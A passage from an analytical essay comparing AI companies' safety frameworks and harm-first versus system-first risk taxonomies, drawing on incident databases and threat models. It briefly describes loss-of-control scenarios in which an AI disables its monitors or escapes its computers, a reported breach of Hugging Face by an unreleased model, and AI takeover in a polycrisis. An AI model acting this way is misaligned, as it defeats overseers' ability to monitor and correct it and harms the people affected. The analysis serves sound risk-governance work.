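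In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. All three cyber outcomes now include "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". This makes them closer to harms than before, although Meta does not say how many casualties or how much money would qualify.

A model no longer has to uniquely enable a scenario to be rated critical. It is also critical if, while still in development, it could "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor. If it could do so only after deployment, the risk is high. The model that tripled successful attacks would probably still be rated high, but it could now be critical if it posed that danger before release. The target in the cyberattack scenario also now has typical security instead of the best available, so a less capable model could reach the threshold.

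The consequences of reaching a threshold are milder, however. According to Meta's change log, the response at the critical level went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", which is fair for the tests and the reports Meta promises to publish but harder to defend for decisions about development and release. The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 version also let work resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards. But development at the critical level now depends on catastrophic risks being "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define.

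The new framework does include test scores. Meta first gives a model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates its cyberattack risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75 per cent or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back deployment until it has run harder tests. For example, the high rating would be confirmed if the model broke into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

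The first test is stricter than its 75 per cent limit suggests. If all puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solved a puzzle on 13 per cent of single attempts would reach the limit, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. Being strict makes sense for a test meant to rule out danger. But although Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, it doesn't explain how it got from casualties or financial losses to 75 per cent, or to its other example figures. For instance, it would accept a model that refused or safely answered 80 per cent of the questions in a test on biological weapons, and 40 per cent when testers used typical tricks to get around its safeguards.

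### When the harm is too uncertain to list

Meta deliberately does not start from harm for loss of control, a category it added in 2026. The category's two outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour during operation. In one scenario, new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. In another, the AI disables its monitors.

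Meta argues that nobody can reasonably foresee many of the harms that could follow from losing control of an AI system, or when they would happen, but that many of the paths to those harms involve the same few failures of control. It assumes that a system people can no longer control would eventually do catastrophic harm, because expecting such a system always to work as intended is unrealistic.

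This is a good objection to a strictly harm-first taxonomy. If a hundred different disasters all depend on nobody noticing what an AI is doing, analysts can work on monitoring without listing the disasters. Avin and colleagues' critical systems have a similar advantage. But the list of failures may be incomplete. Meta has not yet set thresholds for AI escaping from its computers, or for people gradually becoming unable to supervise systems they depend on, because it considers the available tests too immature.

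The same applies to AI that operates physical infrastructure, which Meta discusses under "physical autonomy". Its examples include power grids, so this is the closest the framework comes to the winter blackout. Meta describes the sample outcome in terms of harm (large-scale death, injury or property damage), but the only scenario it develops is a deliberate attack, for instance with a swarm of drones.

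### How OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses this definition to decide which abilities to track. An ability qualifies if it meets five criteria. Four are close to Meta's, and the fifth is that OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source.

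Three abilities qualified, and each has a High and a Critical threshold. If a model reaches High, OpenAI needs strong safeguards before releasing it, or at least tighter security. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

| Tracked ability | Critical threshold | Harm OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes a biological threat without human help | Possibly millions of deaths |
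| Cybersecurity | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Catastrophe through hacked military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own |
| AI self-improvement | The model fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | New risks appear faster than OpenAI can manage them, including loss of control |

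OpenAI therefore uses harm to decide what goes on its list, but its categories are abilities. The "harm" in the third row is a situation in which harm becomes more likely. Meta has the same difficulty with loss of control.

The criteria can also remove a serious harm from the list. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Manipulation fits the criteria badly because it is hard to measure, often works slowly and existed long before AI, but none of this shows that it does less damage.

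Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The threshold for deaths is at least forty times lower than "thousands", and the threshold for damage is at least two hundred times lower than "hundreds of billions".

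If OpenAI had derived its ability thresholds from the amount of harm, they should have fallen too, but they barely changed. The second tier for biology still describes a model that gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. The third tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

One reasonable defence is that the same ability could be the right threshold for concern under either definition, since a novice who can make a biological weapon might kill 50 people or 5,000. But this is unlikely to be true of every ability. A model that helped criminals shut down one hospital network might cause 60 deaths and have no realistic way of causing thousands. The definition of severe harm seems to help OpenAI choose subjects but not decide how much ability is too much.

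### A threshold in use

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical cybersecurity threshold to a model called Astra because, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached it (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This conclusion concerned Astra's abilities and did not depend on the model having harmed anyone.

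When a model has Critical abilities, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI announced stricter security and monitoring and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, but it did not announce a complete halt. Twenty-seven days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level and describes much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

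So the threshold led to safeguards, and OpenAI released the model once it judged them sufficient. The test established what Astra could do, but not whether it was safe to release, which depended on how well the safeguards would work against people trying to get around them.

In the same month, OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds set mostly in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also links the changes to an incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

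### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The other three frameworks also connect severe harm with abilities, but in different ways. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's definition has nearly the same figures. By 2025, Anthropic had organised the policy around thresholds for abilities such as significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction, or doing the work of an AI researcher.

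Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, briefly describes reasoning backward from harm. The company would study how a model could cause severe harm, then identify the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in it. It calls these thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, several of them refer to harm directly. For example, a model reaches the first level for cyberattacks if its help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Read literally, this definition requires an estimate of expected harm with and without the model, which a test of hacking skill cannot provide by itself.

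Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracks three AI abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. It rates each from low to critical. This division is not based on the four areas of harm in Microsoft's own harms modeling.

| Framework | Does harm define the categories? | Does harm set the level of concern? |
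|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Partly: the outcomes sit inside domains such as cybersecurity | In words only |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No, but it selects them | It sets a minimum for inclusion; the thresholds are abilities |
| Anthropic, 2023 and 2025 | No | It mainly explains why the abilities matter |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No | Yes in the wording of several thresholds, without numbers |
| Microsoft, 2025 | No | Partly: harm to security and public safety informs the ratings |

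### The EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to a harm-first taxonomy. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. An appendix describes risks in four separate lists:

- **Types of risk:** risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole.
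- **Nature:** characteristics such as how quickly a risk develops, whether it spreads or cascades, and whether people can reverse the damage.
- **Sources:** what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the tools, access and circumstances it operates with.
- **Specified risks:** chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

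The first list describes what people could lose, so a company that follows the procedure starts near the harm. The company uses the five types to list possible risks, then considers the nature and sources of each to decide which are systemic, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. This separates harms from sources, much as Gipiškis and colleagues recommend.

Every company must also assess the four specified risks, which are mostly causes. These may matter more in practice because a company can't leave them out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* currently lists only these four. OpenAI may have considered other risks and rejected them for good reasons, but the open-ended search has added nothing to its published list. A financial crash caused by interacting AI agents would be a risk to society as a whole, but nobody working from the four headings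 would think to look for it.

The code also uses abilities as the basis for deciding how much risk to accept. For each specified risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also take into account the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The company chooses and justifies the tiers itself.

### Why companies act on abilities

A company can test before release whether a model can find software flaws. It can observe any resulting cyberattacks only after people have used the model, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Tests also give engineers a fairly clear question to answer, while a limit on deaths would require them to predict what thousands of strangers will do.

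Some thresholds fall between the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds, for which developers test how much a model would help someone carry out a predefined threat scenario and use the result as a proxy for risk. According to the Forum, the biosafety thresholds that companies had published were typically slight variations on whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat. This agreement makes companies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place, since the companies read and borrow from one another's frameworks.

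Harm can also come before release, as in the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. Testing itself may do damage, so companies have good reason to apply some safeguards during development instead of waiting for test results.

Tests can also miss abilities. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get it to perform. It has therefore treated some models, starting with Astra, as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

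### Setting thresholds from acceptable harm

Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung reply to this approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly set the maximum acceptable risk. For example, a risk threshold might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

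They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people care about an ability mainly for what it could lead to. But estimates of risk are much less reliable than tests of ability. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should play a more direct part in those decisions.

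An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose society will accept at most 10 additional expected deaths a year from a model that could help novices make a biological weapon:

additional deaths = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

If five groups try each year and a success kills 1,000 people on average, the model may raise the chance of success by at most 10 ÷ (5 × 1,000), or 0.2 percentage points. If groups succeed 0.1 per cent of the time without AI, they may succeed at most 0.3 per cent of the time with it. The company would set its capability threshold at the amount of help that causes this rise.

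The first difficulty is that nobody knows how many groups will try. If 50 groups try instead of five, the permitted rise is only 0.02 points, which makes the threshold ten times stricter.

The company also has to connect the limit to a test. To reliably tell a 0.3 per cent success rate from a 0.1 per cent one, it would need nearly 8,000 people with AI and as many without, and it could not let any of them make a real weapon. So it would test people on harmless laboratory tasks. Suppose AI doubles the proportion of novices who complete each task. If a weapon requires six such steps and they are independent, the chance of making one rises by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If the only groups that can obtain the materials are already skilled, the chance may hardly rise at all. The limit allowed it to triple, so the same test result could mean that the model is acceptable or that it is at about twenty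 times the limit.

A third problem is choosing what to compare the model with. If each new model adds 0.1 points to the chance of success and the company compares it only with the previous model, no model exceeds the 0.2-point limit, however far the total rises. With a fixed baseline, the third model exceeds it. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. But a fixed baseline becomes less informative as other companies release similar models, because withholding any one model may then prevent very little harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

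The Forum also thinks that deciding which trade-offs between risks and benefits are acceptable requires public debate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. So far, California has set a minimum size for a catastrophe but no maximum probability, and the EU's code leaves the limit to each company. Meta refers to "acceptable levels" of risk and OpenAI to risks that are "sufficiently minimized", but neither gives a probability. Even rough numbers would help outsiders judge these decisions. If OpenAI published the highest probability it would accept of 50 deaths, and of several thousand, outsiders could check whether the same ability threshold makes sense for both.

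## Does starting from harm find risks that other starting points miss?

Starting from harm probably finds some risks that other approaches miss, but the evidence is indirect and comes from comparing lists of risks with records of real incidents. None of the studies discussed here had several teams assess the same AI system, each from a different starting point, so the answer depends heavily on argument.

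### The case for starting from the system

A company that decides by testing what its models can do already starts from the system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument for doing so. Engineers in the nuclear and space industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely accidents are and how much damage they would do. An engineer assessing a power grid can break it into generators, transformers and breakers, then combine the failure rates of the parts. Nobody can yet do this with a modern AI model, which may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs, so past failures may be a poor guide to future ones.

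They therefore sample possible hazards from a taxonomy with four top-level categories:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows that could help cause harm, such as biochemistry.
- **Affordances:** the access, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as an unrestricted internet connection.
- **Impact domains:** where the harm lands, such as people's bodies, public institutions or ecosystems.

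Assessors take one item at a time, hold everything else fixed, and ask what would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level. Suppose the grid company in the blackout example replaced its scheduler with a more general AI model. An assessor would hold the model's knowledge and access fixed and ask what much better planning could lead to. The model might learn which schedules tired engineers approve without checking, and produce more of those. Someone who had studied only past blackouts would have little reason to think of this.

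Wisakanto and colleagues expect the largest harms to come from AI systems that are good at doing something harmful. Ordinary tests are better at finding systems that fail at a known task.

The method is also partly harm-first. Its fourth category lists places where harm can occur, and assessors trace pathways in both directions. They might work forward from advanced reasoning to an attack on critical infrastructure, or backward from the mass manipulation of a society to what it would require, such as detailed knowledge of human behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues work backward to keep the analysis tied to real outcomes and to check whether the forward analysis is complete. Assessors also choose which pathways to pursue partly by how severe the harm could be.

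The method comes with a spreadsheet for assessors. When the paper appeared, the spreadsheet was still an early version in its first user tests, so it is unknown whether the method finds more risks than a simpler one.

### The case for starting from harm

Poor records of past failures matter less when you start from kinds of harm. A new AI system may bring new causes, but people can still lose only what they already have, such as their lives, savings or freedom. Meta gave much the same reason for starting from outcomes.

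Many causes lead to the same few losses, and victims are harmed just as much by an accident as by an attack. A precaution against such a loss, such as backup power for hospitals, can help even if nobody foresaw the cause.

Starting from harm also narrows the search. If a system has a total of 20 capabilities, kinds of knowledge and affordances worth examining, they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors examine pairs, but for larger groups they recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination. A list of serious harms helps assessors decide which combinations to examine first.

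Starting from harm can miss risks because analysts can only work back to causes they think of. Someone who asked in 2005 how a company might lose money to fraud would have thought of forged letters and stolen passwords, but probably not of a phone call in a near-perfect imitation of the chief executive's voice. Someone who started from the ability to copy voices could easily have thought of that call.

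### Tracing 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines which failures occur with which harms in 499 incidents involving generative AI, drawn from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, is separate from the makers of ATBench. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and every failure that contributed. They trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and resolved every disagreement through discussion, so the final labels don't show how often they first disagreed.

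They ended up with 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failure modes in four. Six of the harm categories illustrate the pattern.

| Harm category | Times recorded | A common failure | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Malicious use | A fraudster imitates an executive |
| Political and economic | 106 | Malicious use | Fake pictures of a candidate |
| Psychological | 69 | Malicious use | Pornographic images of a real person |
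| Financial and business | 62 | Malicious use | A scam that uses a celebrity's face |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Problems with data collection | A developer gathers personal data from the internet |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Hallucination | A lawyer cites court cases that don't exist |

These numbers only partly support the idea that many causes lead to a few harms. Malicious use was the most common failure behind each of the first four categories, and most of those cases involved deepfakes. An analyst who started from harm would have reached deepfakes four times, while one who started from malicious use would have found them once and could then have traced them to all four kinds of harm.

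About 60 per cent of the incidents involved a problem with how people used the AI, while about 24 per cent involved a fault from its development or testing. Most of the incidents hurt people who had not used the AI. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's abilities mostly address harms to its users. These findings are a good reason to ask early who could be hurt. But Wisakanto and colleagues include misuse in their pathways, so the findings count against a narrow focus on the model more than against their method.

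In some cases, the harm required two failures. The fake court cases did damage because a model invented them and a lawyer didn't check them. Neither a developer's list of model faults nor a law firm's list of staff errors would have included both failures.

Li and colleagues also compare their results with a study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. In that study, most victims had been using the AI directly, and most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues found that most victims had not been using the AI directly, and that malicious use was the most common failure, though it occurred in only 198 of their 499 incidents. Harms to autonomy were the most common in both studies. If generative AI explains the differences, it changed the victims and the causes more than the leading harm, which is roughly what supporters of a harm-first approach would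 predict. But the two teams also used different methods, and the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents.

The data have other limits. News reports rarely establish causes, so Li and colleagues treat the links between failures and harms as correlations. Deepfakes attract news coverage, while problems that companies find during testing may never become public. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

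### What developers and researchers write down

Rao and colleagues compared real incidents with the risks people list in advance. In July 2024, they collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the website Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained nothing useful, often because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned 37,401 risks, including many repeats. They used a language model to sort these mentions into the seven domains of *The AI risk repository*, then compared the mentions with the 967 risks the repository had collected from published research and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

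| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44 per cent) and about the model's failures and limitations (37 per cent). These concerns were reasonable, since the two domains account for about 51 per cent of incidents. Discrimination and toxicity is the largest single domain, at 27 per cent of incidents, although Rao and colleagues describe malicious use and misinformation, which together account for about 35 per cent, as the largest share.

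The study compared developers with researchers, but nobody told either group where to start. The table therefore does not establish that the groups differed because developers started from the system and researchers from society. A developer filling in a model card may also have left out malicious use because the template seemed to be about technical limits.

The percentages measure how often a risk is mentioned, so a low percentage doesn't mean the risk was missed. Four per cent of the developers' mentions is still about 1,500 mentions of malicious use, and a taxonomy needs to include a risk only once. Researchers were also not necessarily wrong to write so much about socioeconomic harm. Rao and colleagues point out that such harm takes longer to appear and is harder to trace, so journalists are less likely to report it.

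The wording of the entries may be more informative than the totals. One developer listed the risk that a video model "outputs realistic faces". This is an ability, which could lead to fraud, blackmail, political deception or no harm at all. Rao and colleagues consider the entry too vague to help anyone reduce the risk, and they recommend that every entry at least describe the situation in which harm might occur. To do this, a developer who starts from the system would have to trace each risk to a harm.

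### Do people agree on which harm occurred?

A list of harms is only useful if different people would classify the same event the same way. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) made this consistency part of how they built the list in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. More than 25 volunteers worked from earlier taxonomies and the AIAAIC Repository, which then held over 1,500 incidents and issues. Their taxonomy has nine types of harm, from physical to environmental, and 69 specific harms.

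Between February and April 2024, members of the group tested the list in nine rounds. They made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, looked for disagreements, and revised the definitions each week. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They expected the average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improved, but they reported no values in their account of the tests.

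Even a high value would have been weak evidence, because the people who tested the definitions had also written them. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had yet tried the taxonomy. Li and colleagues later used it as one of two starting points for their list of harms, which suggests that outsiders can work with it, though they had to make privacy a separate category and rework several other entries.

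Abercrombie and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with eight others. Only four of the nine cover environmental harm, and only four cover damage to reputation. So two teams that start from harm could miss different risks because they use different lists of harms. The choice of list may matter as much as the decision to start from harm.

### Why the records say little about catastrophes

Li and colleagues recorded physical harm only nine times in 499 incidents, including five cases of loss of life. None came near a million deaths. If the incidents were a random sample, finding no catastrophe among 499 would show only that fewer than about one incident in 170 is catastrophic, at 95% confidence (0.994⁴⁹⁹ is about 0.05). They are not a random sample, so even that limit is unreliable.

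The categories are also too broad for this purpose. Abercrombie and colleagues define loss of life as accidental or deliberate, "including suicide, extinction or cessation", so one person's suicide and the end of humanity would get the same label. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of near-term harms, but a company could not learn from agreement on the label whether people can recognise a path to extinction.

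Common failures may also differ from catastrophic ones. Deepfakes dominate the recorded incidents because they are easy to make and report. A model that can help design a virus might not appear in any incident database until someone has used it to design one.

### Slow loss of human influence

Lists of harms work best for events. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any single event. In this scenario, AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more tasks, and companies and governments that hand decisions over to it get ahead of those that refuse. Eventually AI systems make most of the important decisions, although none of them seized power.

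He gives two reasons why this could turn out badly even if the systems work well. Many systems would serve one group against others, as a trading system serves its owner. They might also pursue whatever is easiest to measure. An AI told to raise national income might choose heavily polluting industries that leave people worse off. People could find it hard to reverse course, because the powerful might benefit from it, any group that stopped using AI could lose out to its rivals, and few people would understand what caused the problem.

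Someone waiting for a harm to report would see a series of improvements. A harm-first taxonomy instead lists the end state, as "lasting loss of self-government" in the short list proposed earlier, and works back from it. The loss becomes permanent only if people hand over decisions and cannot take them back. This suggests checking, long before that point, whether a tax office, for example, could still run for a month without its AI. But someone has to think of the end state first, and then decide how much dependence is too much.

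The reply is weaker for another outcome that Bales considers, in which life under AI control is tolerable but humanity misses a much better future. Nobody would be worse off than before, so a list of damages would omit it. An analyst could define harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but no one can say what that would be over several centuries.

### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI into "decisive" ones, caused by a single overwhelming event such as a takeover, and "accumulative" ones, caused by many smaller harms that gradually weaken a society. Bales describes Kasirzadeh's work as complementary to his own.

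In the simplest form of accumulation, the harms from separate incidents add up. Regulators can address this by counting related incidents together, as EU rules already require for computer failures in finance.

Adding up small harms misses a more dangerous case, in which they use up the capacity to survive a large one. Suppose a region's hospitals have 1,000 spare beds, and a bad epidemic fills 800. A cyberattack closes one ward, a failed AI booking system drives away nurses, and a budget cut closes another ward. Each event removes 100 beds and kills nobody. The next bad epidemic leaves 100 patients without a bed, although the hospitals could have handled it before these losses and nothing in the incident records looks serious.

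An analyst who starts from "hospitals cannot treat the sick" could find this problem, because they would naturally ask how many beds are spare. The remedy is to set a threshold for what is left as well as for the size of each loss. An alarm set at 850 beds would go off after the second loss, whatever had caused it. This is one of the better arguments for starting from harm, since a developer studying its booking system would have no reason to count beds. But the remedy works only for reserves that somebody can measure, and trust in public institutions is much harder to measure than beds.

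Wisakanto and colleagues handle accumulation differently, by giving assessors a list of ways a risk can grow as it moves through society. The list includes "accrual", in which small harms add up, and "correlation", in which many organisations use similar models and make the same mistakes. In their example, a bias in medical diagnosis builds up over many patients, spreads between health care providers that use similar systems, and becomes normal as doctors adapt to it. An analyst working backward from harms could use the same list.

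### Harms that make each other worse

Bales's main argument is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another much worse, and that the combined result will be an existential catastrophe. He means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or something like a permanent dictatorship. He uses the word "polycrisis" for a set of harms that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

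For the first step, he discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The second step is the most important. He could have gone through the harms in pairs, but he looks for a more general mechanism and finds it in harms that weaken a society's ability to respond to *any* problem. He describes four ways this could happen:

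- Inequality creates a group of ambitious people with no route into the elite, who may try to overthrow it.
- Constant emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. He argues that catastrophe could still follow through extreme concentration of power or the gradual loss of control. A polycrisis would also make an AI takeover easier, because AI systems might already hold a lot of power and a divided society would be slower to stop them. A less capable system could therefore succeed.

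He intends only to show that such a catastrophe is possible, and his argument does that. He deliberately focuses on cases where the harms outweigh the benefits, though he notes that interactions can also help, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. The argument doesn't show how often harms would reinforce one another or how often they would prompt people to act.

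Listing deaths, money and infrastructure in separate rows hides the interactions between them, but a short list makes those interactions easier to look for. Five categories of harm form ten pairs, which gives 20 questions if the analyst asks whether each harm in a pair makes the other worse. A team could discuss those questions in a day or two. A team that starts from the system has to examine many more combinations before it reaches the harms.

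An analyst could also treat the ability to respond as a critical system, alongside food and power, and ask what could damage it. This approach follows from Bales's mechanism and would cover interactions among three or more harms, which a search through pairs could miss. The severity scale would also have to change, because a single rating would be misleading for a cyberattack on hospitals that would kill 100 people in a normal year and 5,000 during an epidemic.

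### Harms without a precedent

When Li and colleagues began coding incidents, they combined two existing lists of harm. One harm they found, which they recorded 26 times, was on neither list. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", which occurs when AI-generated material floods a place meant for human work. Several magazines, for instance, received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped accepting submissions online.

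Only one of 41 harms was completely new to them, which is some support for starting from a list. A broad heading such as economic loss would have covered the wasted time of short-story magazine editors, but it probably would not have led anyone to foresee that harm.

The system-first approach does better here. Suppose an analyst had asked what would happen if writing a passable story took almost no effort. Anyone who reads work from strangers, including employers who read job applications, would soon receive far too much of it. The analyst could predict this without a precedent, using only what the system can do and some knowledge of who depends on writing being slow.

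Supporters of a harm-first approach can reply that categories should be based on what people value, so that new harms at least fit into a category, and that analysts should also reason forward from causes to find harms they would otherwise miss. This reply concedes that working back from harms is not enough to find unprecedented ones. But a system-first taxonomy can similarly miss risks from abilities that nobody knows a model has. Wisakanto and colleagues say that their most detailed entries are illustrations and that assessors must add their own.

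### Near misses

A harm-first analyst who looks only at the damage an incident did may overlook the greater harm it could have done. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, caused a dip in the US stock market. Judged only by its damage, the incident was a small financial loss, but someone studying catastrophes would also want to know why the dip didn't become a crash.

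Harm-first taxonomies can include near misses. Abercrombie and colleagues have annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. A harm counts as potential if reports suggest it was reasonably likely, much like Hoffmann and Frase's "harm issue". This is better than assuming the worst case, as Li and colleagues do, because it keeps near misses separate from real losses. But it still depends on reports, and near misses rarely make the news. An engineer who starts from the system and logs every malfunction will have a more complete record of them.

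The records are more useful when analysts combine them. In the fault tree for the winter blackout, the region loses power if the scheduler makes an unsafe schedule, the engineers miss it, and the protection equipment fails, which it does 5 per cent of the time. For every blackout, there would be 19 near misses in which only the equipment kept the power on. If the equipment relied on the same bad forecast as the scheduler and failed half the time, there would be one near miss per blackout. The ratio of near misses to blackouts shows how much protection the last safeguard provides. Both events are rare on any one grid, so companies would have to pool their records to estimate the ratio, and they could do that only if each had filed its near misses under the blackout that almost happened.
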